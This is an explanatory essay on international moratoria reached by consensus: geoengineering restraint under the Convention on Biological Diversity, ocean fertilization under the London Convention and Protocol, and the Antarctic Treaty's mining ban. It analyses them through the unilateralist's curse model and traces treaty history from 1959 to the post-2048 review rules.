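# International moratoria made by consensus: geoengineering, ocean fertilization and Antarctica

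## One actor, many affected: the problem and the three treaty systems

A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity, for a set period or until stated conditions are met. Governments have tried to agree such halts for activities whose effects cross borders, and in three treaty systems they have done so largely by consensus. This means a meeting adopts a decision without a vote if no participating state formally objects. The states party to the Antarctic Treaty ban mining in Antarctica. The Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (the states bound by it) called in 2010 for restraint on geoengineering. The Parties to the London Convention and the London Protocol, two treaties on dumping at sea, agreed in 2008 that ocean fertilization should not go ahead except as research. None of the three systems has a body that can compel a state to obey.

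Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate or the oceans to counter climate change. Its most debated form, solar geoengineering, would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with sulfate particles in the upper atmosphere. Ocean fertilization means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea to make plankton grow and take up carbon. The London treaties define ocean fertilization by its purpose. According to *London Convention and London Protocol*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the definition covers any human activity whose principal intent is to stimulate the ocean's primary productivity (roughly, the growth of its plant life), but excludes conventional fish farming and artificial reefs. Adding the same amount of iron for a different main purpose can therefore fall outside the rules.

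### The most optimistic judgment decides

Solar geoengineering may need only one participant, whereas cutting carbon emissions fails when too few states take part. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes releasing sulphates into the stratosphere as cheap and easy for any country, and thinks most cities could afford it too. The cooling would reach everyone. Ocean fertilization poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), in *Marine geoengineering*, warns that it may disrupt food webs and cause harmful algal blooms. Currents can also carry the material beyond the waters where a ship released it.

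Armstrong probably makes the sulphate case sound too easy, because money is only one constraint. A government that wanted to cool the planet would have to fly aircraft openly for years while stronger states looked for ways to make it stop. A trial iron release needs only a ship and a few weeks, but a trial of that size would have no measurable effect on the climate.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the general problem and uses geoengineering as one of its opening examples. In this hypothetical case, twenty nations have the means to release sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the harms and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost a degree. Each nation asks whether the project would be good for the world, and the most optimistic one decides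 for all of them. The unilateralist's curse is the resulting bias toward acting too often when any one of many actors can act for all.

The reasoning comes from auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated the goods. Suppose that a project has a true value below zero, so that the world would be better off without it. Each of N agents estimates the value with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. Let p be the chance that any given agent makes this mistake. All N agents avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

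P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and this rises towards certainty as N grows. The individual estimates need not lean towards optimism at all. Bostrom and colleagues assume symmetric errors, as likely to be too low as too high, with a standard deviation of 1. A project whose true value is −1 then has roughly even odds of going ahead once four agents are able to launch it.

If ten governments each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one will go ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the project needs the consent of all ten, they must all make the same mistake, and the chance falls to 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

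If the project is lawful unless all ten governments agree to ban it, one mistaken government can block the ban, so the chance that the ban fails is again about 65%. The government that blocks the ban is also the one that would have gone ahead with the project. In this model, then, a ban by consensus passes only when no government wants to act, and it changes nothing on the day it is adopted. The ban can become useful later, if a government changes its mind or a newcomer acquires the technology, because no single state can lift it.

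Requiring unanimity can also block good projects. If each of ten governments independently has a 90% chance of recognising a good project as good, all ten will approve it only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If each were free to act alone, at least one would almost certainly launch it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, because any one member can block an initiative and so the most pessimistic member decides the outcome. Their examples include vetoes in the UN Security Council and treaties that take effect only when every signatory ratifies.

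Majority voting does much better on these assumptions. Six or more of the ten governments would approve the harmful project about once in 7,000 cases and the good one more than 99% of the time, so Bostrom and colleagues include majority voting among their remedies. Governments are reluctant to use it on matters this important because the losers must then comply, leave or find a way not to be bound.

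### The default

The ten governments followed the same unanimity rule in two of these cases but got opposite results because the defaults differed. The default is what is allowed or forbidden if the states fail to agree. Requiring consensus restrains action that is prohibited by default and protects action that is permitted by default.

The two London treaties cover the same activity but have opposite defaults, and a state can belong to either or both. IMO's *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* explains that the London Convention of 1972 forbids the dumping of some listed materials, requires a special permit for others, and requires only a general permit for anything else. The London Protocol of 1996 forbids all dumping except of the materials it names, an approach also known as a positive list. An unlisted substance can therefore be dumped with a permit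 under the Convention, but under the Protocol those who want to dump it must first persuade the other Parties to allow it.

Two amendments to the Protocol, one to loosen it and one to tighten it, have fallen short of the same threshold for taking effect. In 2009 the Parties adopted an amendment to let states export carbon dioxide for burial under the seabed, which the Protocol had prevented. In 2013 they adopted another to make their restriction on ocean fertilization legally binding. Such amendments take effect only after two thirds of the Parties accept them. IEAGHG, a research programme on carbon capture, complained about this requirement in *Slow progress again on ratification of the London Convention’s export amendment*, when the Protocol had 50 Parties. By October 2024 it had 55, so 37 had to accept. According to the London Convention and London Protocol's *Report of the Forty-Sixth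 Consultative Meeting and the Nineteenth Meeting* (2024), 11 had accepted the export amendment and six the 2013 amendment on geoengineering.

Slow ratification therefore kept the old export prohibition in force and prevented the new prohibition from taking legal effect. According to EPA, the Parties gave would-be exporters a way around the delay in 2019 by agreeing that states could apply the export amendment provisionally while they waited. A default prohibition is hard to change, but Parties that want to change it have some room to devise alternatives.

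### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation assumes that governments err independently. But they read the same journals and often use the same climate models, so a flaw in the science could mislead all of them. If the ten governments were always right or wrong together, the harmful project would go ahead 10% of the time whether each could act alone, a majority had to approve or everyone had to consent, so requiring consensus would give no extra protection. Real errors are presumably partly correlated, which makes the risk under consensus higher than one in ten billion.

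It also assumes that each government acts on its own first impression. A careful government would consider that if nineteen others could do this and have not, they may have seen a reason not to. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high such a government's estimate of a project's value should be before it acts. If the values of possible projects and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for two agents is to act only on an estimate above 0.54, and for four agents only on one above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can make this correction in practice, so they turn to norms and institutions instead.

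The assumption of shared aims is the least realistic one for international politics. A hot, low-lying country and a cold oil exporter could agree on every fact about solar geoengineering and still want different temperatures, without either being mistaken. When such states withhold consent, their refusal is weak evidence about whether the project is good for the world, and their reasons may have nothing to do with the project.

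In May 2026, Belarus, Canada and Türkiye asked the Antarctic Treaty meeting in Hiroshima to make them Consultative Parties, the states with a say in decisions. The main legal test is substantial scientific research in Antarctica. Japan, as host, encouraged the other parties to judge each application on its merits. None succeeded, although Türkiye had strong support. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) describes how the Belarusian and Canadian applications became entangled after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Belarus supported Russia, and Ukraine is a Consultative Party. Russia questioned whether Canada did enough Antarctic science.

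Consensus is also a little weaker than the unanimity in the worked example, because it requires only that no government objects. A government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet and let it pass. Blocking the proposal means objecting in front of allies and trading partners, and a state with only a mild preference may not think that worth the trouble. Consensus should therefore be easier to reach than ten independent votes in favour, but an adopted decision may have less support than the word "consensus" suggests.

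Whether the curse does much harm overall is a separate dispute. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has mostly been beneficial, and Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that the successes may just be more memorable, and that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that some extra unilateralism did them good. Armstrong accepts the theory but expects the problem to be manageable wherever institutions already exist, because negotiation forces governments to share what they know. In that account, the powerful accept the result, at least grudgingly, and the few weaker objectors are overruled, whereas a consensus rule gives those objectors a formal right to block the decision.

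### Three systems compared

The Antarctic Treaty dates from 1959 and has 58 Parties. Of these, 29 are Consultative Parties, each with what Ferrada calls a de facto veto. The other 29 can support the treaty's general aims but have no say in its decisions. The treaty has a secretariat in Buenos Aires and allows inspectors into every station at any time, but no administrative body oversees its implementation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in *Antarctic Treaty*.

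The Convention on Biological Diversity is far larger, with 196 Parties listed in the United Nations' official register of the treaty, *Convention on Biological Diversity*. The United States signed it in June 1993 but never ratified it. The Parties make decisions at a periodic Conference of the Parties (COP). They decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance. Their 2010 decision on geoengineering is not legally binding, but many people treat it as a ban, which makes it a de facto moratorium.

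The London meetings also seek consensus, but the Protocol allows the Parties to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote and lets dissenters exempt themselves. The London Convention and London Protocol meeting recorded that when the Parties removed sewage sludge from the list of permitted wastes in 2022, the change took effect the following January for all except the few that had given notice that they could not yet accept it. In the Antarctic system, by contrast, a single Consultative Party's objection stops a measure for everybody.

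| | Antarctic Treaty system | Convention on Biological Diversity | London Convention and Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1959 | 1992 | 1972 and 1996 |
| Parties | 58 (29 Consultative) | 196 | 87 and 56 |
| United States | Yes | No | Convention only |
| Decision rule | Consensus of the Consultative Parties | Consensus | Consensus in practice; two-thirds vote possible on Protocol amendments |
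| Legal force of the restraint | Binding | Not binding | 2008 resolution not binding; 2013 amendment not yet in force |
| Default | Mining: prohibition. New marine reserves: no protection | Permission in law, with a standing call for restraint | Unlisted wastes: permission under the Convention, prohibition under the Protocol |

The last row of the table simplifies the defaults. Antarctica has both kinds, so the same rule that protects the mining ban can also hold up new protection at sea. In the London system, the difficulty is whether spreading iron to grow plankton counts as dumping. According to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), on marine carbon dioxide removal, the Parties' answer is that research may fall outside the definition of dumping if it meets certain requirements, while deployment counts as dumping and should not be allowed. The Parties gave that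 answer in a resolution, so a state that reads the treaty differently remains free to say so.

American membership matters because the United States has the money, ships and companies to act alone, but it has not joined the biodiversity convention or the London Protocol, the stricter of the two London treaties. It does attend the London meetings and, according to EPA, already applies most of the Protocol's provisions through its own ocean dumping law.

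### Three tests of restraint

The easiest test to apply is whether anyone carried out the activity at scale, but it is also the easiest to misread. Antarctica may have no mines because countries respect the ban, or because digging through ice costs more than mining the same minerals in warmer places. For ocean fertilization and solar geoengineering, "at scale" has to mean well beyond a research trial, enough to affect the climate or a large stretch of sea.

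Past attempts help show whether a rule restrained people or they simply weren't interested. If a company had a ship, a cargo and investors, and gave up because a government refused it a permit, the rule probably had some effect. A public condemnation that leaves the operator free to sail again is weaker evidence. At sea, much depends on the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, which has the main legal power over it.

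Under consensus, a rule's formal survival is weak evidence that it remains effective, because a single state can block its repeal. A rule can remain formally in place while governments widen its exceptions, decline to ratify its binding version, or let new techniques develop outside its definitions.

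## The Antarctic Treaty: frozen claims and decisions by consensus, 1959 to 1987

By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. In 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay, near the tip of the peninsula, fired a machine gun over the heads of a British team coming ashore. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the seven claims, and each reserved the right to make its own.

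Scientists then made the claims harder to enforce. Twelve states ran Antarctic projects during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme, and some built stations in sectors that others claimed. According to Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice*, three of the four active Soviet bases stood in territory that Australia claimed. Australia could protest but had no realistic way to remove them.

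Representatives of the twelve states met 60 times in Washington between June 1958 and October 1959 to prepare a treaty, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Casey and the Antarctic Treaty negotiations*. The twelve signed it on 1 December 1959, after a formal conference. The U.S. Department of State's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* instructed the American delegates not to sign unless the seven claimants and the Soviet Union also signed, so any of those eight governments could have blocked the treaty by refusing to sign. The final text required all twelve states to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. Argentina, Australia and Chile were the last to ratify, all on 23 June 1961, and the treaty took effect that day.

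### Claims on hold

*The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1959) has fourteen articles, and the other thirteen depend on Article IV. Under the first paragraph of Article IV, a state that joins the treaty does not give up a claim it has already made. Nor does it give up any basis it may have for a claim, a provision that protected the Americans and the Soviets. It also remains free to recognise or reject other states' claims. Under the second paragraph, nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

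France tried unsuccessfully to remove part of this bargain on the second day of the conference. Its draft kept the protection for claimants but left out the clause protecting states that refused to recognise their claims. Herman Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation to the Conference* says the Americans told the French that they would protect the claimants' rights only if the treaty also protected states that rejected the claims.

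In an ordinary territorial dispute, a state strengthens its claim by occupying the land and weakens it by staying silent when a rival does so. Each side therefore has a reason to move first and to answer the other's moves. Under Article IV, Argentina gains no legal title by building another hut on the peninsula, and Britain can ignore the hut without weakening its own claim. The treaty restrains claimants mainly by denying such acts any legal value, so it has less need for a body that could punish them.

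Claimants still sometimes tried to strengthen their claims. In January 1978 an Argentine woman gave birth at Esperanza, the Argentine army's station at Hope Bay. The government had flown her there late in her pregnancy, plainly hoping that a native-born population would help its claim. Under Article IV the birth had no such effect, but it broke no rule, and other governments could leave it unchallenged without harming their own positions.

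The treaty did not fully settle who has jurisdiction over people in Antarctica. Article VIII places only inspectors, scientists on exchange at another country's station, and the staff who accompany either group under the sole jurisdiction of their own country. If a tourist from a country outside the treaty committed a crime on the peninsula, Argentina, Britain and Chile could each assert jurisdiction as the local sovereign, and the treaty would oblige them only to consult. At the second consultative meeting, in 1962, Britain presented a proposal on jurisdiction that American officials called modest. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Report on the Second Consultative Meeting Under the Antarctic Treaty*, the British moved to withdraw it at the first signs of Chilean opposition.

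Under Article XI of the treaty, a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it agrees. A claimant that expects to lose can refuse, though it must keep looking for a settlement by other peaceful means. The American negotiators had wanted the court to have compulsory jurisdiction over disputes that consultation failed to resolve.

### Weapons and inspectors

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It allows soldiers and military equipment if they support research or some other peaceful purpose, because several countries relied on their armed forces to supply their stations. This makes a violation harder to recognise from a distance, since the same transport aircraft could deliver scientists or weapons.

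Article V prohibits nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, but it was nearly much weaker. In November 1959, Phleger informed Washington in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* that Australia and Argentina had jointly proposed to forbid non-military explosions "except after prior notice to and consultation among" the parties. A state could then have gone ahead with an explosion after consulting the others, even if they objected. The Soviet delegates wanted to delete everything after the word "Antarctica", which would have made the ban absolute. Argentina and Chile also preferred a complete ban, as did New Zealand, whose second choice was to allow explosions only with unanimous consent.

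The negotiators adopted the complete ban, which made prohibition the default before the consensus rule took effect. If they had adopted the weaker wording, any single Consultative Party that wanted to keep the option of an explosion could later have blocked a ban. Under the adopted text, international rules on nuclear energy can replace the prohibition only if all the Consultative Parties have joined the agreement that contains them.

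The Americans would not sign without an effective right of inspection. Article VII lets each Consultative Party send observers, who must be its own nationals, anywhere in Antarctica at any time. All stations, and all ships and aircraft loading or unloading there, must be open to them at all times. Observers may also survey any area from the air. Each party must give the others advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to send, so observers can compare what a government declared with what they find.

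In January 1980, about a month after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, a five-person American team set out from McMurdo, the main American station, on the icebreaker Polar Sea. The team, led by R. Tucker Scully of the State Department, inspected six stations in six days: two Argentine and one each from Britain, Chile, Poland and the Soviet Union. According to Scully, in *Inspection of non-U.S. stations In Antarctica*, all six received the inspectors warmly, and the team found no violation of the letter or spirit of the treaty. The five earlier American inspections had been similarly friendly.

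Inspectors who visited for only a few hours could have missed a lot, and Scully was describing a programme that the State Department wanted to continue. But in early 1980 the American government would have had strong reason to publicise a Soviet violation, so its clean report on the Soviet station Bellingshausen is some evidence that the station complied with the treaty. The team's last stop was Esperanza, an army-run station with resident families. It passed inspection, which suggests that the treaty's prohibitions are narrow.

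Inspections have been infrequent. NTI counts a little over 50 between 1961 and 2015, or about one a year, most of them since 1980. Australia, one of the more active inspectors, has carried out 12 since 1963, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. The *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), by the Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States, collected complaints from countries that use the system. France cited the cost and the need for ships and aircraft, which many countries lack. Argentina and South Africa noted that inspectors return to some stations often but had not visited others since 1998, when an environmental agreement added to what inspectors check. Some of the neglected stations are small, seasonal or out of use, so the gap is less serious than it appears.

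Inspectors also cannot order anyone to stop. Their reports go to the other Consultative Parties, which can complain and negotiate. Inspection is therefore best at reassuring a government that might otherwise build a military base for fear that a rival was secretly doing so. It would do little against a government that openly decided to break the rules and accept the consequences.

### Why the founders accepted a veto

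Article IX provides for regular meetings at which the Consultative Parties exchange information and recommend measures to their governments. Representatives at the meeting adopt a measure by consensus, but it takes effect only when every government entitled to take part in that meeting has approved it. A government that let a measure pass at the meeting can still quietly delay it for years by not approving it.

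The early measures took effect quickly. According to *Measures Approved or Recommended Under Article IX* (1961), the first meeting, in Canberra, unanimously adopted a set of recommendations in July 1961, and they came into force nine months later. One encouraged governments to keep exchanging their research plans. By contrast, the parties agreed on rules in 2005 about who must pay for environmental emergencies, and by 2024 nine countries had still not approved them, according to Bloom's *The Continuing Value of Consensus-Based Decision-Making in the Antarctic Treaty System*.

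Some negotiators had wanted majority voting, but the claimants refused any procedure that would let others outvote them. Although claimants held seven of the twelve seats, three of them disputed the same land, so the seven could not count on voting together. Any state that joined later would also almost certainly have no claim, and today claimants hold seven of 29 seats. The United States and the Soviet Union had the opposite worry at the start, that the claimants could unite and outvote them, so a veto protected both sides.

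Evan Bloom, who used to lead the American delegation to these meetings, thinks that much the same interests still sustain the rule. Claimants do not want any measure to erode their claims, and other countries do not want any to strengthen them. Countries with large research programmes do not want others to dictate how they run their stations. Bloom adds that abolishing the rule would itself require consensus. As a former official of a government that benefits from the veto, Bloom may be inclined to value it highly, but the account fits the negotiating record of 1959.

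Making decisions by consensus was slow. According to one contributor to *Desarrollo de la Antártica*, a volume from the University of Chile, a significant agreement took at least six years when the parties met every two years. A government would raise the subject at one meeting, and the parties would discuss it or shelve it at the next. At the third they might adopt a recommendation, sometimes so diluted that it was almost useless. Governments could take another two years to approve it. Delegates worked under fixed instructions from their capitals, so a misunderstanding in the instructions could delay an agreement by an entire meeting cycle.

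The parties learned to keep contentious subjects out of the main meeting. When they agreed to protect Antarctic animals and plants in 1964, they left seals to a separate convention, signed in 1972, because commercial interest in sealing could have prevented agreement on the rest. They took the same approach to krill and fish in 1980. *Diplomatic culture and institutional design* attributes the treaty's endurance largely to this habit of avoiding controversy, along with vague wording that each government could interpret in its own way. The meetings therefore went smoothly partly because nobody proposed the most divisive subjects. Even a permanent secretariat was too sensitive in 1959, because Argentina, Australia and Chile feared that an international body might weaken their claims, and the treaty had none until 2004.

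Changing the treaty is harder still, because Article XII requires all the Consultative Parties to agree to an amendment and then ratify it. Other parties then have two years to ratify, and any that do not are deemed to have withdrawn. Since 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, any Consultative Party has also been able to call a conference to review it. The conference can approve an amendment by a majority of all the parties, including a majority of the Consultative Parties, but the amendment still takes effect only if every Consultative Party ratifies it. If that has not happened within two years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later.

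A majority therefore cannot force a change on a single objector, but it can threaten to leave. That threat would be hard to carry out, because a claimant that left would release its rivals from their promise not to use activity in Antarctica against it, and a state without a claim would lose its right to inspect. No party had withdrawn by the time *Diplomatic culture and institutional design* reviewed the treaty's first sixty years.

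### Argentina and Britain in 1982

In April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. Both countries were founding Consultative Parties with overlapping claims and several stations on or near the Antarctic Peninsula. Neither attacked the other's stations there, and the fighting stayed north of 60° South, where the treaty area begins.

On its own this is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them. The Antarctic stations had little military value, winter was coming, and both navies had more urgent things to do. Events just north of the line are more informative. Argentine forces captured the British research station on South Georgia, at 54° South, in the first days of the war. Argentina had also set up a station in 1976, which it described as scientific, on Southern Thule, an island group farther south that both countries claim. Britain protested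 that the station infringed its sovereignty, and British forces removed it in June 1982. The station stood about 60 kilometres outside the treaty area. Had it stood inside, Article IV would have denied it any value as evidence of ownership, and Britain would have had much less reason to object.

Diplomats from the two countries continued to meet on Antarctic business throughout the war. Both delegations attended the first meeting of the new commission on Antarctic fisheries, which opened in Hobart in May. Both also attended the opening of talks on mining in Wellington on 14 June, the day Argentine forces surrendered in the Falklands. Either government could have used its veto to block all business while the other was present.

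Self-interest explains the rivals' attendance at least as well as goodwill does. The consensus rule counts only the parties present, so a delegation that stayed away would have lost its chance to object while its rival helped to draft rules for land that both claimed. It could still have withheld approval afterwards, but it would then have been the only party opposing a finished text. Attending was also safe, because each side could veto any rule it opposed.

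### Malaysia and the outsiders

A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it. Article X therefore obliges each party to make "appropriate efforts", consistent with the United Nations Charter, to ensure that no one acts against the treaty's principles in Antarctica, but it does not list those efforts. A party can control its own companies and expeditions, but against an outside government it can do little beyond applying diplomatic pressure and refusing to help. In practice, bringing outside states into the treaty was more effective.

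American instructions in 1959 were to oppose letting in countries with "a merely political interest in Antarctica". The treaty nevertheless allows any member of the United Nations to join, and other states if all the Consultative Parties consent. But under Article IX a newcomer has a say in decisions only while it is conducting substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. The founders have a say whether or not they do research.

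The text presents this as an entitlement that a state earns through science, but it does not define "substantial" or specify who judges whether a state qualifies. The existing Consultative Parties took on that role. They decide by consensus, so a qualified applicant can still fail, as three did in 2026. Ferrada explains that since 1998 an applicant must also have joined the treaty's environmental protocol. *Diplomatic culture and institutional design* describes the research test as a barrier of both cost and expertise, because few countries can afford a polar programme and the rest must work with a country that already has a station. Poland joined the treaty in 1961 but became a Consultative Party only in 1977, the year it opened its own station. It was the first country to gain that status after the original twelve.

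In September 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, challenged this arrangement by telling the United Nations General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the international community, much as the deep seabed did under the new law of the sea. The General Assembly took up the "Question of Antarctica" in 1983 and asked the Secretary-General for a study. Malaysia and its supporters objected that a small, mostly wealthy group of countries was making decisions in private about a continent that nobody owned. They could also point out that South Africa, then under apartheid, held a veto as a founding member while most African countries had no say.

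The General Assembly urged the Consultative Parties in 1985 to exclude South Africa from their meetings. In 1986 it asked them to halt their mining talks until every country could take part. These resolutions passed by large majorities and could embarrass the Consultative Parties, but they were not binding, and most treaty parties refused to take part in the votes. South Africa kept its seat and the mining talks went on.

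The Consultative Parties responded to the campaign against the treaty by widening their membership. From 1983 they also let parties without a vote attend their meetings. India had sent two expeditions by early 1983 but had not yet opened a permanent station. It joined the treaty that August and became a Consultative Party in September, together with Brazil. China joined in 1983, opened its first station in early 1985 and became a Consultative Party that October. These were three of the largest developing countries and might have led the campaign, but each now had a veto and so a reason to support the treaty.

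It is hard to tell how much of this Malaysia caused. India and Brazil had planned their expeditions before Mahathir spoke, and the prospect of minerals was attracting governments anyway. *Diplomatic culture and institutional design* finds that membership grew by an average of 9% a year from 1978 to 1989, as the parties negotiated over fisheries and then mining, and that it grew fastest in 1985 and 1987. But the existing members gave India consultative status less than a month after it joined, which suggests they were in a hurry to have it on their side. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011.

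Admitting the critics made them less likely to act outside the system, but it also gave more governments the power to block decisions. There were 20 Consultative Parties by the end of 1987. If each member independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass about 54% of the time with twelve members and 36% with twenty. *Diplomatic culture and institutional design* reports that jointly submitted papers fell from 10.4% of the total in 1961–1980 to 5.5% in 1981–2000, then recovered to 12.9% in the following two decades. The fall is some evidence that the larger group was also less cohesive, though new members may simply have needed time to find partners. Those that arrived in the 1980s also joined during negotiations over mining, which the 1959 treaty neither allows nor forbids by name.

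## The ban on Antarctic mining, 1977 to 2026

The negotiators of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty thought it too early to deal with minerals. By 1970 survey companies were asking governments whether they could prospect in the seas around Antarctica, according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of the US State Department's handbook on the treaty. No government could give them a useful answer, because Article IV had frozen the territorial claims without settling them. The United States would not have recognized an Australian licence, for example, so a company that found oil under one could not be sure of keeping it.

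The Consultative Parties asked a group of scientists how dangerous mining would be. The scientists concluded, in effect, that the risks were great but not great enough to rule it out from the start. In 1977 the parties agreed to "urge their nationals and other States to refrain" from exploration and exploitation while they made progress towards rules. This moratorium was weak because it only urged companies to refrain, and because a government that grew impatient could say that progress had stopped.

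The parties did not agree to negotiate until 1981, and did so only by adding a paragraph on sovereignty that both the claimants and their opponents could accept. The talks lasted six years and ended in Wellington on 2 June 1988 with the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988), or CRAMRA.

### How CRAMRA would have licensed a mine

CRAMRA prohibited any mineral activity that did not follow its procedures, which covered three stages. Prospecting meant looking for promising areas with surveys, samples and drill holes no deeper than 25 metres. Exploration meant examining a particular deposit, including by deeper drilling. Development meant production and related work.

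Prospecting needed no permission, but the sponsoring government had to give nine months' notice describing the area, the minerals sought, the methods and the likely environmental effects. The prospector could keep commercially valuable data secret for ten years, or longer if its government certified that the data still had commercial value.

Drilling for a deposit would have been much harder to arrange. If a Japanese company had wanted to explore for oil in the Weddell Sea, Japan would have asked a new commission, consisting mainly of the Consultative Parties, to open the area. A scientific committee would have advised on the request, and a meeting of all CRAMRA's Parties would have given its view. The commission could take most substantive decisions by a three-quarters majority, but it could open an area only by consensus, so any one member could have kept the Weddell Sea closed indefinitely.

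Once the commission had opened the area, no single state could have stopped a project. A committee of four claimants, including those with claims in the area, and six other states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, would have taken over. Approval would have required two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. If all ten states voted, a project would have needed seven votes, including at least three from claimants and four from the others, so two claimants together could have blocked it.

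An approved company received exclusive rights to explore, which gave it the security that companies had lacked in 1970. It needed a second permit to start production, but the committee had little ground to refuse it if the company's plans had not changed and no unforeseen harm had come to light.

CRAMRA also barred companies from applying to explore until separate rules on liability for damage had taken effect, and the commission had to adopt those rules by consensus. The treaty parties' 2005 rules on environmental emergencies, which governments have been slow to approve, covered less ground but still took nine years to negotiate, as Bloom recounts. At that pace, CRAMRA might have kept Antarctica closed to mining for decades, even though its text formally provided for mines.

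### Australia and France refuse

CRAMRA could take effect only after 16 Consultative Parties ratified it, including every state needed to form the committees for all parts of Antarctica. Each committee had to include the states that claimed its area, along with the United States and the Soviet Union. Any one of the seven claimants or these two states could therefore block the convention by not ratifying it.

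CRAMRA opened for signature in November 1988. Two months later the Argentine supply ship Bahía Paraíso ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked diesel fuel, and in March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled crude oil in Alaska. Environmental groups were already campaigning against the convention. In May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign. France also refused, and the two governments proposed a complete ban on mining instead. Australia's motives were mixed, because its treasurer, Paul Keating, had objected that CRAMRA gave away too much of the country's claim to the minerals.

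Either government could have blocked the convention without persuading anyone else. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* lists 19 signatories, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but no ratifications. China, Czechoslovakia and Japan signed after Hawke's announcement, so Australia had evidently not convinced them by the time they signed.

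Mining remained legal after Australia and France blocked CRAMRA. The only restraint left was the voluntary pause, which governments had adopted in the expectation that rules would follow. Supporters of CRAMRA warned that rejecting it could leave Antarctica with no mining rules, which was a reasonable legal concern. But a company was unlikely to pay for drilling without exclusive rights, and CRAMRA was the only proposed agreement that could have given it rights that rival governments would respect. Blocking it therefore also made mining less likely. Australia and France could take the risk because no company was about to drill.

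The other governments came to support a ban within about two years. By April 1991 negotiators in Madrid had agreed on a draft ban that the Consultative Parties could lift only unanimously. The United States then insisted on an easier way out of the ban. Daily Maverick (2023), a South African news outlet, quotes a committee of the US House of Representatives, which explained in 1992 that Washington would accept an indefinite ban but not a permanent one, in case it ever needed the minerals, and had made a withdrawal clause a condition of signing. The United States thus loosened the ban with the same power to refuse that Australia had used against mining.

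The parties adopted the new agreement in Madrid on 4 October 1991. All 26 states that were then Consultative Parties had to ratify it, and it took effect on 14 January 1998.

### The 2048 question

Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (the Madrid Protocol) reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." States may not join with reservations that exempt them from any article. The Protocol has stronger rules on disputes than the 1959 treaty. If two Parties disagree about Article 7 and cannot agree within 12 months on how to resolve the dispute, either can take the other to arbitration, or to the International Court of Justice if both have chosen that court. The arbitrators may not rule on territorial claims and cannot enforce their decisions.

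The ban has no time limit, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, although many people believe that it expires in 2048. There will be no automatic review that year, according to the Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. Until January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect, the Consultative Parties can amend Article 7 only if they all agree and all ratify. After that, Article 25 offers a second route, which begins when any one of them requests a review conference.

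The table shows what a government would need if it decided in January 2049 that it wanted to mine in Antarctica, assuming there were still 29 Consultative Parties, as in 2026, and 42 Parties to the Protocol, as in 2023.

| Step | Requirement | In numbers | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a review conference | A request from one Consultative Party | 1 of 29 | None fixed; the conference meets "as soon as practicable" |
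| Propose a mining regime | Binding rules on whether and how mining may happen, which protect every state's position on sovereignty | One text, as part of the amendment | The ban continues until the regime is in force |
| Adopt the amendment | A majority of the Protocol's Parties, including three quarters of the 1991 Consultative Parties | 22 of 42, including 20 of 26 | None |
| Bring it into force | Ratification by three quarters of the current Consultative Parties, including all those of 1991 | 22 of 29, including all 26 | No deadline |
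| Withdraw instead | An adopted amendment that has not entered into force | Any Party | Three years after adoption, then two years' notice |

Calling the conference is easy, but the government would have to arrive with a complete licensing system, which would mean negotiating something like CRAMRA again. Seven of the 26 older Consultative Parties could then vote it down. The seven claimants are all among the 26, so they could do this alone if they thought the new rules threatened their claims.

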